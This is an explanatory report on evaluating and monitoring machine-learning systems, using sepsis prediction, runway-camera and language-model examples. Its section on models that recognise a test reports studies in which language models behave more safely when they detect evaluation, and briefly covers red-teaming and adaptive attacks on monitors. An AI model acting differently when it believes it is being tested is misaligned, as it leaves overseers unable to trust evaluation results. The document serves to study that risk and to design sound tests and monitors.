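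University of Michigan researchers measured an AUC of 0.63 for the Epic Sepsis Model, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to the definition of sepsis in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that definition by recognising patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Singh considered Epic's definition of little use to hospitals or patients, though he did not call its analysis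 wrong.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits and stays in four health systems, all of which had tuned it first (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026).

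| Health system | AUC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. But the thresholds differ so much that one hospital can't safely copy another's. At Michigan, Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases. The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases.

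Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model locally. Yet the second version, like the first, came into wide use before it had been widely tested. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but no large study across several independent health systems had appeared. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### How many trials without a failure?

A sepsis program fails often enough that its error rate can be measured directly. For a system that should almost never fail, the best test result is usually no failures. As with the language-model prompts, if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided that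 n is above 30.

For a small failure rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn equals ln 20, which is about 2.996 and is usually rounded to 3.

To support a failure rate below one in a million, a developer needs three million trials without a failure. If each trial is a landing, an airline making 1,000 landings a day would need more than eight years to complete them. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trials. A retrained model may fail in new ways, so the count should start again unless the developer can show that the old results still apply.

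### Dependent trials and selective reporting

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second collects three million in 28 hours. But pictures from one landing share the same runway, weather and light, so they are not independent trials. If each landing lasts a minute, three million pictures come from only 1,667 landings. In the worst case, the network gets all the pictures from a landing right or all of them wrong. The limit on the failure rate is then 3/1,667, or about one in 560.

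When the dependence is weaker, statisticians estimate an effective number of trials,

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group. With 1,800 pictures per landing and ρ = 0.1, three million pictures are worth about 16,600 independent ones. The limit is then roughly one in 5,500, which is still far from one in a million.

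Selective reporting can make a clean result meaningless. A system that fails 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 independent trials without a failure. A developer who runs 20 such series and publishes only the best has a 64% chance of getting at least one with no failures. Readers can't distinguish that series from a single honest one unless the developer committed to the number of trials beforehand and reports every series. Fixing each failure and retesting on the same cases causes a similar problem, since the fixes may work only for those cases.

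### Stress tests and adaptive attacks

Random sampling rarely includes the most difficult conditions, so testers also create them deliberately. A stress test applies natural corruptions, such as fog, blur or sensor noise, at several strengths to ordinary test inputs. For the runway camera, it might show that accuracy holds in light fog but falls sharply in thicker fog, which would help the developer set a minimum visibility in the operating conditions.

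Such a test can miss unlisted corruptions and combinations of listed ones. Ten corruptions at five strengths each give 50 cases, but pairing different corruptions gives 1,125 more. Artificial fog may also differ from real fog, so a developer should check the results against some pictures taken in real fog.

Unlike corruptions, which arise by chance, an attacker looks for the worst case. An adaptive attack, the kind that defeated many early image defences, must account for everything around the model when it targets a deployed system. If a detector screens pictures before they reach the classifier, the attack should search for a picture that passes the detector and changes the label. Testing the detector and classifier separately does not show whether such a picture exists.

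The tester should also allow as many attempts as a real attacker would have. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63%. Even if the attack fails in testing, a better one may still work.

### Simulation and rare-event search

Simulation lets a developer test situations that are too dangerous to create in reality or too rare to wait for. Suppose a severe gust occurs in one landing in 10,000. The developer can simulate 3,000 landings that all include one. If the guidance fails in 60 of them, or 2%, gusts cause about two failures per million landings. Finding 60 such failures by simulating landings with gusts at their normal frequency would take about 30 million runs.

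This estimate depends on the assumed frequency of gusts. If gusts are five times as common as assumed, the failure rate is ten per million. A search program can find failures even faster by adjusting the wind, light and camera angle step by step towards a failure. But the share of its runs that fail does not estimate the system's failure rate, because the program selects dangerous runs on purpose.

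A simulator also omits some conditions of real use. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes simulated tests of AI agents for customer service, which ran 100 interactions in under ten minutes. The tests caught failed calls to other software and a faulty server configuration. But the simulator used invented responses in place of any software that stores or changes data, so the tests did not cover delays, stored data or the effects of the agent's actions.

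### Red-teaming and replayed conversations

In red-teaming, people or programs play the attacker and look for any way to make a system behave harmfully. Finding a failure proves that it can happen but doesn't establish how likely it is in use. The AI developer Anthropic explains on its Alignment Science Blog that this likelihood depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in use and whether the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. It adds that one model may seem safer than another partly because the testers never found the version of a situation that would make it fail. The 3/n rule doesn't apply when a red team finds no failures, because the team's prompts are not a random sample of what users send.

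Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, also warn that hand-written test prompts can be narrow or unrepresentative. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a paper from the AI developer OpenAI, proposes replaying real conversations instead. Testers take past chats with identifying details removed, have the new model write the next reply, and count the undesirable replies. The resulting rates forecast how often such replies will occur after release, and the developer can later check that forecast.

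*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compared such forecasts for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with real use. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replayed chats predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Tests built from challenging prompts were right 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Those tests may still expose severe failures that are too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary chats. Replay works less well for agents that use files and online services, because someone has to simulate those too. It also can't include requests that people will make only after a new model is available.

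### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, a model receives live inputs but nobody acts on its outputs. Tuttle and colleagues studied the second Epic model this way. During 31,951 hospital stays in 2024, it scored each patient every 15 minutes, and the clinical teams did not see the scores.

The result depended heavily on which scores Tuttle and colleagues counted. The usual method takes one score per stay. For a patient who developed sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every correct one. But staff would receive alerts throughout a stay, without knowing when sepsis would begin. The researchers therefore also checked, hour by hour, whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. This gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for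 every correct one. When they simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after each one, as hospitals often do to reduce the burden on staff, the AUC fell to 0.53.

These figures are for the model without local tuning. At the four health systems that had tuned it, Wong and colleagues found an AUC of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual scores over the next 12 hours.

Shadow operation keeps the model from influencing the data used to judge it. Once staff see alerts, they may order antibiotics in response. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that such orders count towards their definition of sepsis, which could make the model look more accurate than it is. But shadow operation can't show whether staff would respond well to the alerts or whether patients would benefit. For landing guidance, it would also miss errors that build up as each correction changes the next camera image.

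### When people use the model

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, showed how much test results can change when people use the model. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use either one of three language models or whatever they normally would, most often a web search.

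| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using those models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People without a language model had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than people with one, and chose the right action about as often. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often left that condition out of their final answers.

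Standard tests gave little warning of this. On some topics, models scored above 80% on medical exam questions while the people using them scored below 20%. Patients simulated by another language model did better than real people, and their results were at best weakly related to people's results in the same scenarios. The experiment used models from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But a higher exam score alone would not show that they do, so Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before release.

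### Models that recognise a test

A language model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models harmful requests and began each model's written reasoning with a statement that it was being evaluated. The average rate of safe answers rose by 33%, and for one model it rose from 9% to 98%. The experiment shows that recognising a test can change behaviour, but not how often this happens unprompted, because the researchers supplied the statement.

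*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined whether six models recognized tests without being prompted to. A simple calculation on each model's internal values could distinguish test questions from real chats, with an AUC above 0.7, but another AI model that read the answers found signs of awareness in at most 6.1% of them. That low figure depends on the scoring scale. For two of the models, changing the scale from 0–3 to 0–100 raised the share of answers scoring above zero from 3–6% to 57–67%. The difference in internal values may also partly reflect the format of test questions rather than recognition of a test.

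Evidence is mixed on how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Heidari and colleagues cite one study in which stated awareness barely affected test results, and others in which it led to more refusals or fewer covert actions. They also report that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being in a test.

A test can be representative even if the model recognises it as a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that a high-stakes task may look like a test wherever it occurs, so a model would probably be just as suspicious of it in real use. Artificial details that real use lacks are a greater problem. Replayed conversations have few of these details, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that models judged the replays to be tests about as often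 as real conversations. This was not true of traditional evaluations.

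## Can a monitor catch bad inputs and outputs one at a time?

Unlike a test before release, a runtime monitor can react to a case that nobody foresaw. In published experiments, monitors catch some errors but also reject many correct outputs. Whether a monitor makes a system safer depends on how often the model fails and on what the system does after an alarm.

### What monitors measure

| Monitor | Signal | Possible alarm for the runway camera |
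|---|---|---|
| Operating-conditions check | Sensor readings compared with fixed limits | The aircraft is descending too steeply |
| Unfamiliar-input detector | Difference between the input and the training data | The picture is brighter than almost every training picture |
| Uncertainty estimate | How unsure the model is of its output | The network gives "runway" a probability of only 0.55 |
| Consistency check | Agreement with other sensors, earlier outputs or known facts | The predicted corners do not fit the runway's shape |
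| Output filter | Whether the output is acceptable | The guidance calls for a dangerously sharp turn |

An operating-conditions check needs limits on quantities that sensors can measure. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) derived such limits for a self-parking car. They started from hazards, such as hitting a pedestrian, and traced them back to measurable causes. For example, they expressed fog as a visibility in metres and defined heavy rain as at least 0.77 centimetres per hour. Engineers can verify rules this simple, but the rules don't cover anything the sensors don't measure.

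An out-of-distribution detector can flag unfamiliar inputs using simple properties of a picture or the values inside the network. One common method averages the internal values for each class and raises an alarm if a new input's values are far from every average.

The simplest uncertainty estimate is the probability the model gives its chosen label. Another method trains several networks and measures how much their answers differ. Both fail when the networks are confidently wrong.

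For a language model, an output filter is often a second model that scores each answer for harm, and the system withholds any answer that scores too high. The filter has to process the text before the user sees it, which delays the answer.

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that EASA's guidance calls for monitoring a model's inputs, outputs and internal picture of the situation. They broke the internal values of a runway network into 512 recurring patterns and used 34 of them to detect when the network had not found enough of the features it needs. This monitor had an AUC of 0.96, but the dataset was artificial.

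### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns an uncertainty estimate into a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A monitor can raise an alarm whenever the set does not contain exactly one label. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual procedure:

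1. Set aside n labelled examples that the model did not see in training.
2. Give each one a score that is high when the model does badly, such as 1 minus the probability of the right label.
3. Choose an allowed miss rate α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new input, keep every label whose score is no higher than that.

With 500 examples and α = 0.1, the position is 451. If the score at that position is 0.8, the set for a new picture contains every label to which the model assigns a probability of at least 0.2.

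The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the 500 examples and the new input are equally likely to arrive in any order. The new input's score is then equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking, so it has a 451/501 chance, or just over 90%, of being among the lowest 451. This holds for any model, although a poor score produces sets too large to be useful.

The 90% is an average over all inputs, so it does not limit the error rate among the outputs a monitor accepts. Suppose half of the inputs receive a single label, which is right 80% of the time, and the other half receive every possible label. The sets contain the right label 90% of the time, but if the monitor accepts only the single labels, one in five accepted outputs is wrong. Barber, Candès and colleagues explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) that no method can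 guarantee exact coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the data.

Very low miss rates also require a lot of data. For a target miss rate α and n labelled examples, the formula in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) returns every possible label if α is below 1/(n + 1). A target of one in a million therefore requires at least 999,999 labelled examples before the formula can rule out any label.

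Distribution shift breaks the exchangeability assumption, and an attacker can break it too. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) proves a weaker guarantee for data that are not exchangeable. The guaranteed coverage is the original coverage minus three error terms, so if the terms add up to six percentage points, it falls from 90% to 84%. To use this guarantee, someone has to find valid upper bounds on those terms for the data in question.

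In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) used the method to enlarge the box a network draws around a runway. They measured how far each side of the box would have to move to enclose the whole runway in the calibration pictures. Dividing an allowed miss rate of 10% equally among the four sides leaves 2.5% for each. The larger box is more likely to contain the runway, but it gives the next stage of the landing system a less precise crop.

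### Checking an output against known geometry

A consistency check can find errors that the network itself is sure about. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted a method that satellite navigation receivers use to find faulty signals. Their network predicts where the four corners of a runway are in the picture, with a standard deviation for each coordinate. The monitor then works in three steps:

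1. Find the aircraft position and orientation that best explain the predicted corners, given the runway's real dimensions.
2. Calculate where the corners should appear from that position.
3. Divide each difference by its standard deviation, then add up the squares, with a correction for having fitted the position to the same corners.

The four corners give eight coordinates, and position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom to test the fit. If the standard deviations are right, the sum exceeds 9.2 for only 1% of good predictions, so a threshold of 9.2 gives a 1% false-alarm rate.

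In one picture, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. Valentin and Katz's team added the same error to their other test cases, and the resulting sums were clearly separate from those for ordinary predictions. The networks process 30 to 60 pictures per second on a consumer laptop.

The check cannot detect errors that are consistent with each other. If all four corners move together, they may match a real view of the runway from another position. A second source of position data, such as satellite navigation, could reveal the mistake if it does not share the same fault.

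### Handing over to a simpler controller

An alarm prevents harm only if the system can respond safely. In an architecture called runtime assurance, a complex model normally controls the system, and a simple, trusted controller takes over when a monitor raises an alarm. The trusted controller might brake a vehicle to a stop or make an aircraft climb away from the runway. Engineers can verify this controller and the switching mechanism by conventional methods, so the safety argument no longer requires the complex model to be right every time.

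The system has to switch to the trusted controller while that controller can still avoid harm. A car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 19 metres to stop. If the monitor and brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car travels another 3 metres. The alarm therefore has to come at least about 22 metres before an obstacle, and an alarm at 10 metres would be too late even if it were correct.

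Engineers can prove that the switch will happen in time if they have reliable measurements of speed and distance, but not if the distance comes from the neural network that the monitor checks.

### Most alarms are false when errors are rare

Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 100,000 outputs. A monitor catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct outputs.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
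|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct outputs | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms (fewer than 2%) are real. The monitor still reduces the error rate among accepted outputs from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500. Whether this is worth 4,995 false alarms depends on the fallback. Taking another picture is easy, but abandoning a landing uses fuel and time. If the fallback is to alert a person, that person will probably learn to ignore the alarms, because there are more than 50 false ones for every real one.

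Reducing false alarms improves this ratio far more than catching the remaining errors would. Catching every error would add only ten real alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 100 false alarms, so nearly half of all alarms would be real.

Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If each picture has an independent 5% chance of causing a false alarm, 30 pictures have a 79% chance of causing at least one. A developer can require several alarms in a row before the fallback starts, but this delays the response to a real error.

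### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a network that draws a box around a runway. They trained the network on 6,410 artificial pictures made from satellite images. The main test used 2,212 artificial pictures of 79 other runways. An output counted as correct only if the network found the runway, drew no extra boxes, and placed its box accurately. (The area shared by the predicted and true boxes had to be at least 70% of the area they covered together.)

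The monitors worked in series:

- The operating-conditions monitor compared the aircraft's position and orientation with limits for a normal approach. It had no data on weather or light.
- The unfamiliar-input monitor measured each picture's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejected extreme values.
- The model-error monitor recorded the ranges of values in the network's last layer for correct training detections, and rejected values outside those ranges.

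The first three columns of results are shares of all the test pictures. The last column follows from them.

| Monitors | Errors rejected | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model errors | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
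| Operating conditions and model errors | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues point out that the monitors complement each other, since all three together reject about half of the errors. But to do so, they reject 41% of all the pictures. Rejecting that many at random would have removed 8.2 percentage points of error, and the monitors removed 9.7. The outputs that the monitors accept are therefore only slightly more reliable than the network's outputs without a monitor.

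The comparison is somewhat harsh on the operating-conditions monitor because a correct output counts as wrongly rejected even if the aircraft was outside the conditions the system was designed for. Dario and colleagues also deliberately used a simple unfamiliar-input monitor, so more sophisticated ones may do better. They conclude that the monitors still reject too many correct outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

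### When the monitor fails with the model

A monitor helps most when it and the model fail on different inputs. If a model fails once in 1,000 inputs and an independent monitor misses one error in ten, an undetected error occurs once in 10,000 inputs. If whatever causes the model's errors also makes the monitor miss half of them, the rate rises to once in 2,000.

Dario and colleagues corrupted the test pictures to show how this can happen. The table gives three of their 15 cases, again as shares of all pictures.

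| Corruption | Model errors | Unfamiliar-input monitor: errors / correct outputs rejected | Model-error monitor: errors / correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 19.9% / 58.7% | 5.7% / 8.6% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% / 13.4% | 6.2% / 10.8% |
| Strong random noise | 81.6% | 81.6% / 18.4% | 4.7% / 8.5% |

Under strong noise, the unfamiliar-input monitor rejected every picture, which is reasonable when four outputs in five are wrong. The model-error monitor flagged only 6% of the wrong outputs but 46% of the correct ones, so its alarms were worse than random. One likely reason is that it checks values belonging to the boxes the network draws, so it has nothing to check when the network misses the runway completely.

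An attacker can also look for a single input that misleads both the model and the monitor, or trigger false alarms to force the system into its fallback. The fallback therefore has to be safe even if an attacker triggers it often.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from detecting errors, because a model can label an unfamiliar picture correctly or a familiar one wrongly. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) measured the difference by simulating a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, using two network designs and 27 collections of altered or new images. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector still missed more than 7% of the errors in most tests, because the networks also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share of errors when the unfamiliar images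 came from attacks or from changes such as blur.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would reject some that the network classifies correctly. In one example, brightening CIFAR-10 images reduced a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. If the detector rejected all the brightened images as unfamiliar, about four in five of its rejections would be unnecessary because the network had classified those images correctly.

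Real detectors can also fail because a classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so its internal values for the two overlapped. A detector that used those values had an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Uncertainty is no substitute, because it can be high for a blurred image of a familiar animal and low for an unfamiliar object.

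Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should score monitors on how well they detect a model's errors. This is right wherever test data with known answers exist. But conditions that nobody has sampled provide no known errors to learn from, so an input's unfamiliarity may be the only warning.

### Scoring a monitor by the harm it prevents

Even an error count can mislead, because some errors are harmless and some false alarms are dangerous. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) propose measuring the harm a monitor removes, the harm that remains, and how much less the system can do because of the monitor. Dario and colleagues used a simplified version of these measures that counts pictures.

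One test used a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians, with a monitor that stopped the car if the camera picture lost contrast or an object appeared too suddenly. In 53 drives, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while faults such as smoke or sun glare affected the camera. The monitor caught about three-quarters of the network's errors on individual pictures and wrongly rejected only 6.5% of the pictures. But it prevented only half of the accidents, since about eight drives would have ended in a collision without it and four still did with it. It also reduced the time the car spent driving by 80%, because a single false alarm ended the drive.

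These results are still biased in the monitor's favour, because the simulated car stopped instantly. A real car needs time and distance to brake, and stopping suddenly in traffic creates its own risk.

Guerin and colleagues also tested a monitor on a drone that chooses an emergency landing site. The monitor caught about 80% of the unsafe sites. But when it rejects a safe site, the drone may have to open a parachute wherever it is. When the researchers compared where the drone would actually land, the monitor helped much less, and in some cases it made the landing more dangerous.

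### Is a certified radius a useful alarm?

A system could calculate a certified radius for each input and raise an alarm when the radius is too small. Guérin and colleagues list detectors that check something similar but don't provide a proof, such as whether the label stays the same after small changes to the input or the network. A certificate is stronger when the attack's norm and size limit are known, because a large enough radius then proves that the attack did not change the label.

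For detecting ordinary errors, the certified radius often adds nothing to a simpler signal. In a Lipschitz network, the radius is the margin divided by a fixed number, so both rank inputs in the same order. In randomized smoothing, the radius ranks inputs in the same order as the estimated share of votes. An alarm based on the radius therefore catches the same errors as one based on the margin or the vote share, at an equivalent threshold. A radius from bound propagation can contain extra information about the network near the input, but computing it may take minutes.

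Requiring a certificate would also cause many false alarms. The largest LipNeXt network for CIFAR-10 labels 92.7% of unaltered images correctly and certifies 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. A monitor that required this radius would reject 11% of all images even though the network had labeled them correctly. Even if it also caught every one of the 7.3% of images with wrong labels, about 60% of its alarms would be false. Requiring a radius of 108/255 would raise the share of all images wrongly rejected to 37%.

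A Lipschitz certificate, unlike a smoothing certificate, can be computed fast enough for a camera, but a Lipschitz network is usually less accurate than an ordinary one. If small digital attacks are not a realistic threat, a developer would probably do better to choose the more accurate network and use labelled data from the intended operating conditions to set an alarm threshold on its margin.

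## How is a decline in performance noticed after release?

Drift monitoring checks for a change over a series of inputs, outputs or errors. A single wrong answer does not show that a model has become worse, because every model makes some errors. How soon monitoring can detect a change depends mainly on whether anyone finds out the right answers.

### Changes in inputs, classes and right answers

In covariate shift, also called data drift, the mix of inputs changes while the right answer for each input stays the same, as when a hospital starts to treat younger patients. In label shift, a class becomes more or less common but its members look the same as before. In concept drift, the right answer for a given input changes.

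Real changes often combine these. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) notes that an epidemic changes how many people have a disease, while mutations and vaccines can change its symptoms.

Concept drift can leave every input statistic unchanged. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical program that predicts sepsis from age alone, and a new microbe that is especially severe in children. If the program raises an alert for everyone over 70 and the hospital admits the same mix of ages each month, the input statistics stay the same after the microbe appears.

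| Age | Patients | Alerts | Sepsis cases before | Sepsis cases after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 200 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| 18–70 | 600 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Over 70 | 200 | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 44 | 62 |

The program's sensitivity falls from 68% (30 of 44 cases) to 48% (30 of 62). But the ages are the same in both months, and so are the alerts, because they depend only on age. No calculation on the inputs or outputs could therefore reveal the decline. To detect it, the hospital needs the labels, which are the diagnoses.

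A visible change in the inputs can also be harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas gave a digit classifier images with motion blur, zigzag lines or a shift in position. Only the shift in position consistently harmed the classifier, though it is arguably the least disturbing to a person.

### Comparing old and new data

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same source. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers and industry articles, lists the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test among the common choices. Suppose 30% of a runway camera's reference pictures have an average brightness below 0.4, compared with 45% of this month's. The test uses the largest such gap at any brightness, which here is at least 0.15. With 500 pictures in each set, the largest gap would exceed 0.086 only about 5% of the time if the data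 had not changed, so the test raises an alarm.

With a million pictures in each set, that limit falls to about 0.002, so the test would detect changes far too small to matter for most uses.

Repeating a test, as a monitor does when it checks every picture, makes false alarms more likely. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a team that rechecks a growing set of results. A method designed for a 10% false-alarm rate stayed within it when the team checked once, at a sample size fixed beforehand, but soon exceeded it when the team checked continuously. Dividing the permitted 10% among the checks keeps the overall rate within the limit but delays detection of real changes.

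The model's outputs can reveal a change in how common each class is. Take the earlier sepsis program with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 88%. If a share π of patients have sepsis, the share who receive an alert is

0.60π + 0.12(1 − π).

If alerts fall from 15.1% of patients to 12.9%, this formula gives a fall in π from about 6.5% to 1.9%. The calculation is valid only if sensitivity and specificity have not changed, which the alert rate alone cannot show.

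### Estimating accuracy without labels

One way to estimate accuracy is to reweight old test results to match the new mix of inputs. If half of the new runway pictures were taken at dusk, the network's measured accuracy at dusk gets half the weight in the estimate.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a model's confidence to estimate its accuracy on unlabelled inputs. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 test inputs correctly. Their method finds the confidence level that 900 of those inputs exceed. If only 820 of the next 1,000 unlabelled inputs exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 82%. In their experiments, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

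However, a model's confidence is often too high, and more so when some classes are rare. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) therefore corrects confidence separately for each class before estimating accuracy.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such estimates usually assume the relation between input and correct answer has not changed. In the example with the new microbe, reweighting and confidence would still give an estimated sensitivity of 68%. These methods can give an early warning about unfamiliar inputs, but they cannot rule out a decline.

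### Auditing a labelled sample

An audit avoids that assumption by having people find the right answers for a random sample of recent cases. If a model had an error rate of 2% at release, a team that audits 400 cases should expect 8 errors if the rate hasn't changed and 16 if it has doubled. If the team sets an alarm at 14 or more errors, the alarm would go off about 3% of the time when the rate hasn't changed and nearly three-quarters of the time when it has doubled.

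The sample of cases the team audits has to be random, or the team has to know how it differs from a random one. A sample made up only of complaints would exaggerate the error rate. The team can audit a larger share of the uncertain cases if it corrects for this. For example, if it audits one in ten uncertain cases and one in a hundred others, it should count each audited uncertain case as 10 cases and each of the other audited cases as 100.

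A second model can make a small audit more informative. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many labels from a second model. Suppose the second model judges 5% of 10,000 unaudited answers to be wrong. On 400 audited answers, it judges 6% to be wrong, while people find 4% wrong. The model's estimate is two percentage points too high there, so the corrected estimate for the unaudited answers is 5% − 2% = 3%. This correction makes the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor, though a better model makes it more precise.

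The combined method was modestly faster than true labels alone in experiments that used one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs per step. As noise increased, an image classifier's error rate passed the permitted limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for true labels alone, and a label-free method raised none during the test. The permitted false-alarm probability was 25%, which would be high for many uses.

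### A test that can run continuously

A sequential test lets a team check after every label without inflating the false-alarm rate. Suppose again that the error rate was 2% at release and that the team wants to detect a rise to 4%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the results so far if the rate is 4%, divided by their probability if it is 2%. It starts at 1 and changes with each label:

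- An error multiplies it by 0.04/0.02 = 2.
- A correct answer multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98.

About 34 correct answers therefore cancel one error. The team raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 20.

If the error rate is still 2%, the average factor for the next label is

0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1.

The ratio then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the team continues.

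If the true rate is 4%, the natural logarithm of the ratio rises on average by

0.04 × ln 2 + 0.96 × ln(0.96/0.98) ≈ 0.0079

per label. The alarm needs a total rise of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes roughly 380 labels. (The average is nearer 410, because the last error usually carries the ratio past 20.) If the rate had jumped to 10%, about 60 labels would be enough.

This test requires the team to specify both error rates beforehand, but Podkopaev and Ramdas's method requires neither. They calculate an upper limit on the pre-release error rate and a lower limit, valid at every moment, on the error rate since release. The method raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance.

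One method for data that keep changing tracks the average error rate since release, which can hide a late decline in performance. If a model's error rate is 2% for the first 10,000 cases and 10% after that, the average does not pass 4% until about 3,300 cases after the change.

### Conformal martingales

A conformal martingale applies the betting idea without using an error rate. As in conformal prediction, each new case gets a score, such as the difference between the prediction and the right answer. If nothing has changed, the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the earlier ones. A program bets that some ranks are more likely than others, and its winnings measure the evidence for a change. If the alarm is set to go off at 20 times the starting stake, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is again at most 5%.

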